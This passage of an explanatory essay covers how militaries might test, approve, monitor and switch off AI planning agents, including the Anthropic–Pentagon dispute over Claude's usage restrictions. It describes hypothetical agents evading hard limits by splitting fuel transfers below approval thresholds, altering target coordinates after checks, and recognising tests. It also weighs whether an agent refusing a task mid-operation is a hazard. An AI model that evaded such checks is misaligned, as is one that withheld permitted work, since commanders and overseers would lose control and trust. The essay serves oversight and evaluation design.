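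Victims have little chance of getting American courts to hold anyone responsible. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A general-purpose model fits this test poorly because nobody can specify precisely what it will do. But another protection covers combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, holding that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force in wartime. Courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends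 to contractors in other circumstances.

The government can still hold a supplier to its contract, so the wording matters. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault in Minab. If the contract never required Maven to detect outdated records, the company may be right about its obligations, even though some users assumed the software did this. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which shows that such a check was possible but not that the company had promised one.

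### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its product. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified US government networks. It refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

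The Pentagon argues that elected officials and commanders decide how to use force within the law, and that a supplier's restrictions could stop a tool from working when forces need it. Anthropic says that it stated its limits openly and that the government punished it for doing so. Both have a point. A planning agent that refuses a task halfway through an operation is a hazard, but if the supplier states its restrictions openly, the buyer can plan around them or choose another product.

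Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside one designation because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Judge Rita Lin also found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude could count as such manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal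 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the government. The company said it was considering further review.

The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse some tasks. Neither court had to decide who would answer for a wrong strike. But a military that insists on "all lawful use" takes on the choice of how to use the model, and will find it harder to blame a supplier for a use the supplier had warned against.

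## Approvals that the evidence could support

A military that decides for itself how to use a model needs to tell its commanders which uses the test evidence covers. A single certificate that the planning agent is safe and effective can't do this, because nobody has the evidence for so broad a claim. Richard and colleagues propose dividing that claim into ten narrower ones that testers could support or refute separately. Many of the methods behind these narrower claims come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them for command and control.

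| Area | Claim | Example from the port operation |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | People rely on the agent only for a defined role and setting | It proposes plans to the planning staff and does nothing else |
| Whole trajectory | Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable | They notice that the agent never checked whether a bridge was intact |
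| Hard limits | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | It blocks a change to the unit screening the main attack until an officer approves |
| Variation | Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs | They know how often the shortlist normally includes a withdrawal |
| Variation | They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted | They find the report that moved the coast road up the list |
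| Memory | A correction reaches everything that depends on the faulty item, in time to matter | Correcting a note about convoys also corrects the drone schedule |
| Assembled system | Testers have measured how the team differs from its parts, and why | They know what merging the three subagents' plans does to quality |
| Assembled system | They can observe and test the messages between agents | They can read and alter what the strike subagent reports |
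| Assembled system | They can trace a failure to its origin and know how errors spread | They can follow a wrong date back to the supply subagent |
| Assembled system | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | They notice that the subagents have begun to favour plans that are easy to merge |

Testers may establish that one shortlist in 50 omits an important option, but the authority that fields the agent still has to decide whether to accept that rate.

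### Declaring where the agent may work

The operating envelope is the declared set of tasks, conditions and permissions within which an authority approves a system. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar because they can't test every journey either. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. Developers therefore declare an "operational design domain", such as daytime motorway driving below a certain speed, and test the skills a car needs there.

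A headquarters could describe the port operation by five conditions, such as the weather and the state of its communications, with three levels for each. That makes 243 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 2,430 runs. Testers could then state how much of the declared envelope they had covered.

But they might choose the wrong five conditions. Weather, road type and speed describe much of what matters to a car, while the outcome of a battle can depend on a deception that nobody on the staff has imagined. A car that leaves its domain can pull over, but a headquarters has to keep running the war, so its officers must be ready to plan by hand, perhaps on the busiest day of the campaign. If the enemy learns that the agent has to stop when a data feed fails, it can easily slow the whole staff down by cutting the feed.

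### Checking the path and blocking dangerous actions

Testers can check much of an agent's path automatically by writing rules about the order of events. For example, a rule might say that the agent must query the no-strike list after the last change to a target's coordinates and before the target joins the shortlist. A program can check this in the logs of any run, however the agent words its reasoning, and the rule still works after the supplier replaces the model. This rule would catch an agent that checked an empty field against the list and then changed the target's coordinates to those of a nearby hospital.

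Such rules cover only the events that the software logs and the mistakes that someone has thought of. An agent can query the right list at the right moment and still draw a bad conclusion. When nobody knows the right answer, testers can run the agent with and without one component, such as a new set of instructions, and see where the runs diverge. This shows what the component changed, but not which run was better. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can improve their standards of correctness for particular claims, but can't yet fully specify good reasoning about an open-ended mission.

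Hard limits apply while the agent is in use. When the model requests a tool, a checker can compare the request with a written policy and block any violation before the software carries it out. Engineers can prove properties of the policy mathematically beforehand, so each check is only a quick comparison. The no-strike filter is a simple example. *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the Army's more general tool, ARGUS, which runs more than 1,000 tests on a language model before deployment and can block malicious prompts or outputs afterwards.

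A checker can only apply rules about facts that a program can establish. It can't apply "don't endanger the main attack", but it can require an officer's approval to reassign any unit within 20 kilometres of the enemy. The agent might still strand such a unit by sending its fuel elsewhere in several transfers, each too small to need approval. Engineers could add a rule about total fuel, but the agent might then produce the same result in another way. Limits work best on what leaves the system, because ensuring that no order goes out without a signature is much easier than ensuring that every order is sensible.

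Some limits depend on a model's judgment, such as whether a report mentions civilians. These limits can be guaranteed only with some probability, and engineers have to trade the model's accuracy against its speed and cost.

### Noticing change and correcting memory

Testers need to know how much an agent's output varies when nothing has changed before they can tell that the agent has changed. To measure this, they run it many times on one task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Suppose 184 of 200 runs (92%) include a withdrawal among the options. A month into the campaign, the testers give the fielded agent the same task 50 times. If 44 runs (88%) include a withdrawal, chance could easily explain the difference. If only 38 do (76%), something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce so large a gap in fewer than one comparison in 100.

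A headquarters would track many such measures, and their false alarms would add up. With 20 measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the staff would get one about every five days. They could raise the alarm threshold, but they would then detect real changes later.

Finding the cause of a change in the agent's behaviour requires better records. Engineers can replay a run with the recorded answers from each database, remove one note from the agent's memory, and see whether the old behaviour returns over repeated trials. If it does, the note was probably part of the cause. The note may still matter if the old behaviour doesn't return, because two notes can each be enough to produce the change. Replay also fails when the altered agent sends a query that the original never sent, since the record contains no answer to it. Identifying the cause doesn't establish whether the change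 was wrong. For example, a new report of mines on the withdrawal route would be a good reason to drop that option.

When a note is wrong, someone has to correct it everywhere it was used. The outdated note about convoys moving only at night may also have affected a summary and a drone schedule. If the software records the sources of each item, it can find both and revise them. Testers can measure how well it does this by planting a false note, letting it spread for three days, correcting it, and counting the items that still depend on the false version an hour later.

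Few deployed systems record where each memory came from, and the source is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Engineers can instead restore the whole memory to an earlier date, but then the agent also loses everything true that it has learned since. Neither tracing memories to their source nor restoring an earlier version undoes actions already taken, such as flying a drone to the wrong place.

### Testing the team

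Tests of the whole team have to cover how engineers connected the agents. Testers can run the same missions while changing one design choice at a time, such as the number of subagents or the rule for merging their plans. Research that Richard and colleagues cite found that the software framework connecting the agents can affect performance about as much as the choice of model, so the approval should specify both the framework and the model.

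Testers can plant an error to see how it spreads. They might change the strike subagent's message from "the rail bridge should be down by day five" to "the rail bridge will be down by day five", then count how many final plans rely on the bridge being down by then. Cemri and colleagues list 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, including unclear instructions and poor checking of results, and testers could plant these too. A separate checking agent at each handover can catch malformed or impossible values, but it will usually pass a false statement that looks normal.

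Abilities or goals that appear only when agents work as a team are harder to test for, because testers can't plant a fault they haven't imagined. Rath has proposed 12 measures of a team's stability, including how the agents use tools and coordinate. A shift in these measures might be an early sign of a new ability or goal, but nobody has validated the thresholds.

Reid and colleagues, also cited in the paper, argue that adding an agent should reopen the approval of the whole team, even if the new agent has passed its own tests. They also warn against building every agent on the same one or two models, because the agents could then all fail together for the same reason. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, as with models that check one another.

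### Approval with an expiry date

An agent's behaviour can change without a new version number, so its approval should expire unless new evidence supports renewing it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that cybersecurity teams already scan new software in the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control as engineers add it and throughout its use. These scans look for weaknesses that an intruder could exploit, but they would not detect that an agent's plans were getting worse.

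A headquarters can monitor an agent's behaviour by keeping a frozen copy of the version the authority approved, with the same model, settings and starting memory. Staff regularly give the copy a sample of live inputs and compare its plans with the fielded agent's. An officer still has to judge which differences are a problem, because some are welcome results of what the fielded agent has learned about the campaign. Comparing against a fixed copy can expose gradual changes that week-to-week comparisons miss. If a monitor compares each week's score only with the previous week's and tolerates falls of up to two percentage points, the score could fall from 92% to 72% over ten weeks without an alarm.

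Some events should end the approval before its expiry date, such as a new model, a new connection or subagent, more stored memory than the tests covered, or behaviour outside the measured range. Richard and colleagues consider it unresolved how large a change in behaviour should lead to retesting or withdrawal. The expiry date limits how long the approval can last after a change that nobody detects. It will sometimes fall during a battle, when a commander will want to ignore it, so the approval should specify who may extend it and for how long.

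The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A military authority could likewise approve monthly updates to the agent's road maps in advance, provided the updated agent passes a fixed set of test missions. Preparing tests in advance would also make Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models less unrealistic, although a new model is probably too big a change for a fixed set of tests.

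The comparison with medicine has limits. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had a tumour, so the manufacturer can learn whether an update improved the software, but a headquarters may never learn who was in a building it struck. Manufacturers also choose when to change their products, while an enemy can suddenly make the agent's knowledge obsolete by changing tactics. The medical regulator is independent of both the manufacturer and the hospital, whereas the armed forces buy, test and use the agent themselves.

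### Qualifying an agent like an officer

Some officers would prefer to qualify an agent as they qualify a person, by training it, examining it and gradually widening its authority. The War on the Rocks essay on commanding agents suggests using a model's results on individual tasks as its qualification record, and assigning it missions that match the tasks it has done well. The essay recommends using these results over the average published by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

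US Army Cyber Command, which defends the army's networks and attacks its enemies', works in much this way. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that each agent has a work role and a "job qualification record", trains for the role, and then goes on a mission while a human watches. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) reports that he said the agents train to the same standard as people, and that the task force had created and trained agents that mimicked human workflows in about 45 days.

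The agents practised in an isolated environment before working on the army's real network. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Eubank as saying that none had "strayed to this point". Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October 2026, people were still checking all of the work, and every team of agents reported to its human team daily, according to MeriTalk (2026).

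An advantage of this approach is that the command learns from actual work as well as examinations, and can withdraw authority as easily as it grants it. A work role also limits what an agent may do, much as an operating envelope does. The command has avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost, and this choice may also make it easier to control when its agents change.

But daily checks may be less thorough than they sound. Eubank told the same conference that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check would cover about three months of an officer's work. The example is probably unusually favourable, but even at a tenth of that speed, an agent would produce far more than the human team could read.

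Retraining creates another difficulty, because correcting a model in one area can make it worse in another, which rarely happens when a lieutenant learns from a mistake. Eubank said that when an agent makes a mistake, staff teach it the right way and it retrains itself. The qualification record then describes an earlier version of the agent, so the task force would need to repeat at least some of the examination after each correction.

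Copies of an agent also share its errors. Suppose 20 headquarters each have an officer with a 5% chance of mistaking a certain decoy for a missile launcher. If their mistakes are independent, the decoy will fool one of the 20 on average. If all 20 instead use the same agent, with a 5% chance of having this blind spot, there is a 95% chance that the decoy fools none of them and a 5% chance that it fools them all. The average is the same, but an enemy who finds the blind spot can exploit it against all 20 headquarters at once. Officers from the same academy also share some habits, but not to this degree.

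Passing an examination is weaker evidence about an agent than about an officer, because an agent's abilities are more uneven and it may recognise the test. Watching the agent at work helps, but how much depends on how quickly mistakes come to light. Supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires 3,000 error-free results. An agent that sorts 3,000 network alerts a day could produce these in one day, if people checked them all and the alerts were independent. An agent that drafts one campaign plan a week would take almost 58 years. Many mistakes on a network are also reversible, so it is a much better place than a targeting cell to expand an agent's authority based on experience.

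The army may also widen its agents' authority for reasons unrelated to how well they have performed. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, after a wargame simulating a war in the Pacific, the army began considering a "risk continuum" that would allow agents more autonomy in wartime. An attack too fast for people to answer may justify the added autonomy, but the agents would be no more reliable than before.

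### The cost of waiting

Testing takes time, and people may die while a useful system waits for approval. If an agent helps a headquarters move its troops before missiles land, each week of delay has a cost. Whether another test is worth that cost depends on what it is likely to find. Counting only lives, the test is worth waiting for if

p × h > b × d

where p is the chance that the test reveals a serious fault that engineers can fix, h is the number of people the fault would otherwise kill, b is the number of lives a working system saves each day, and d is the length of the delay in days.

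Suppose the agent would save two lives a day and the test takes 30 days, so 60 more people would die during the wait. If the test has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would kill 400 people, testing would prevent 40 deaths on average, and the headquarters would do better to field the agent now. If the fault would kill 1,000, testing would prevent 100 deaths on average, and the headquarters would do better to test first.

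Nobody knows how many lives fielding a planning agent early would save, or how many people its errors would kill. Trials have measured how fast such tools produce plans, but a faster plan doesn't necessarily save anyone. Early fielding may mostly protect a force's own soldiers, while the victims of a wrong strike may be civilians, and many people would object to subtracting civilian deaths from soldiers' lives saved. There are also usually options between full use now and no use until later. For example, a headquarters could let the agent criticise officers' plans while testers study whether it can safely propose targets.

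The Pentagon has adopted the argument against delay most explicitly for counter-drone weapons. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 orders officials to treat delay as an operational risk. They must give interim or conditional approval when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. If they don't act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. Every refusal needs a written explanation. A corrected version, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

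The memorandum shows how officials might speed up the approval of planning agents, although it doesn't cover them. Some of its requirements make sense for any system. ExecutiveGov reports that every obstacle to approval must have an owner and a deadline, and that delivering a system counts as success only once operators can use it lawfully and safely. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the counter-drone task force will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. If one headquarters discovers that its planning agent ignores cloud cover, it should likewise tell the others.

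The incentives favor approval, however. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, while the Pentagon's release mentions no similar duty for one who approves. An unsafe approval can also cause harm. In February 2026, border officers near El Paso, Texas, used a military laser to shoot down party balloons they mistook for drug cartels' drones. They had not coordinated with the aviation regulator, which temporarily closed the airspace around the city's airport, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. A perfect safety review of the laser would not have prevented this, because the failure was in how people used it.

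### When an earlier approval carries over

Under the memorandum, the services must rely on an existing safety review of a weapon if the system, its configuration and its use are all the same. They may repeat the review only if a material change has added a new risk, according to the Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This is a good rule for a radio jammer, which emits much the same signal at every base. But two headquarters can run identical planning agent software and still have different configurations, because their agents hold different memories and read different sources.

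If a headquarters in Europe wanted to adopt an agent that a headquarters in the Pacific had already approved, some of the evidence from the Pacific would still apply.

| Evidence from the Pacific | Can Europe reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Code review of the no-strike filter | Yes, if the code and the format of the list are identical |
| Security scan of the software | Mostly, but the European network needs its own check |
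| Test runs on island operations | Only for tasks with similar terrain, sources and enemy tactics |
| Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | No, because it describes other people with another workload |
| Faults found during use | Yes, as problems to test for |
| Six weeks of use without a known fault | Only as weak evidence, because the European agent will have other memories |

Evidence from one headquarters can be reused at the other if it concerns something that is the same at both and the staff can show this. Reuse saves the most time on the parts that engineers can examine completely, which leaves more time to assess the people and the data. A shared threat is not enough to justify reuse, because even if both headquarters face the same model of missile, the European agent may not be reading an up-to-date no-strike list.

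### A certificate for the planning agent

An approval that follows these principles could be short. With invented test results, it might read:

> This headquarters may use the planning agent, in the version and with the connections listed in the annex, to propose courses of action and up to 40 targets an hour to its planning staff. In 3,000 independent test runs, no site on the no-strike list reached the shortlist, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 under the conditions in the annex. The agent may not send orders, direct sensors or weapons, or add connections, and it must stop proposing targets if its copy of the no-strike list is more than ten minutes old. We do not know how often it omits a good option or a report of civilians, how it responds to false reports planted by an enemy, or how it behaves with more than 14 days of stored memory. This approval ends after 14 days,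 or immediately if the model or connections change or the agent's behaviour leaves the range in the annex. The officer named below is responsible for monitoring the agent and has authority to switch it off.

The limit is 40 targets an hour because the reviewers in the earlier example caught far fewer planted faults above that rate. This allows at most 960 targets a day, while the US Army's fires commander in Europe expects 1,500 in a war with Russia. To reach 1,500, the headquarters would have to add reviewers and measure their performance again, or find a senior officer willing to formally accept the extra risk.
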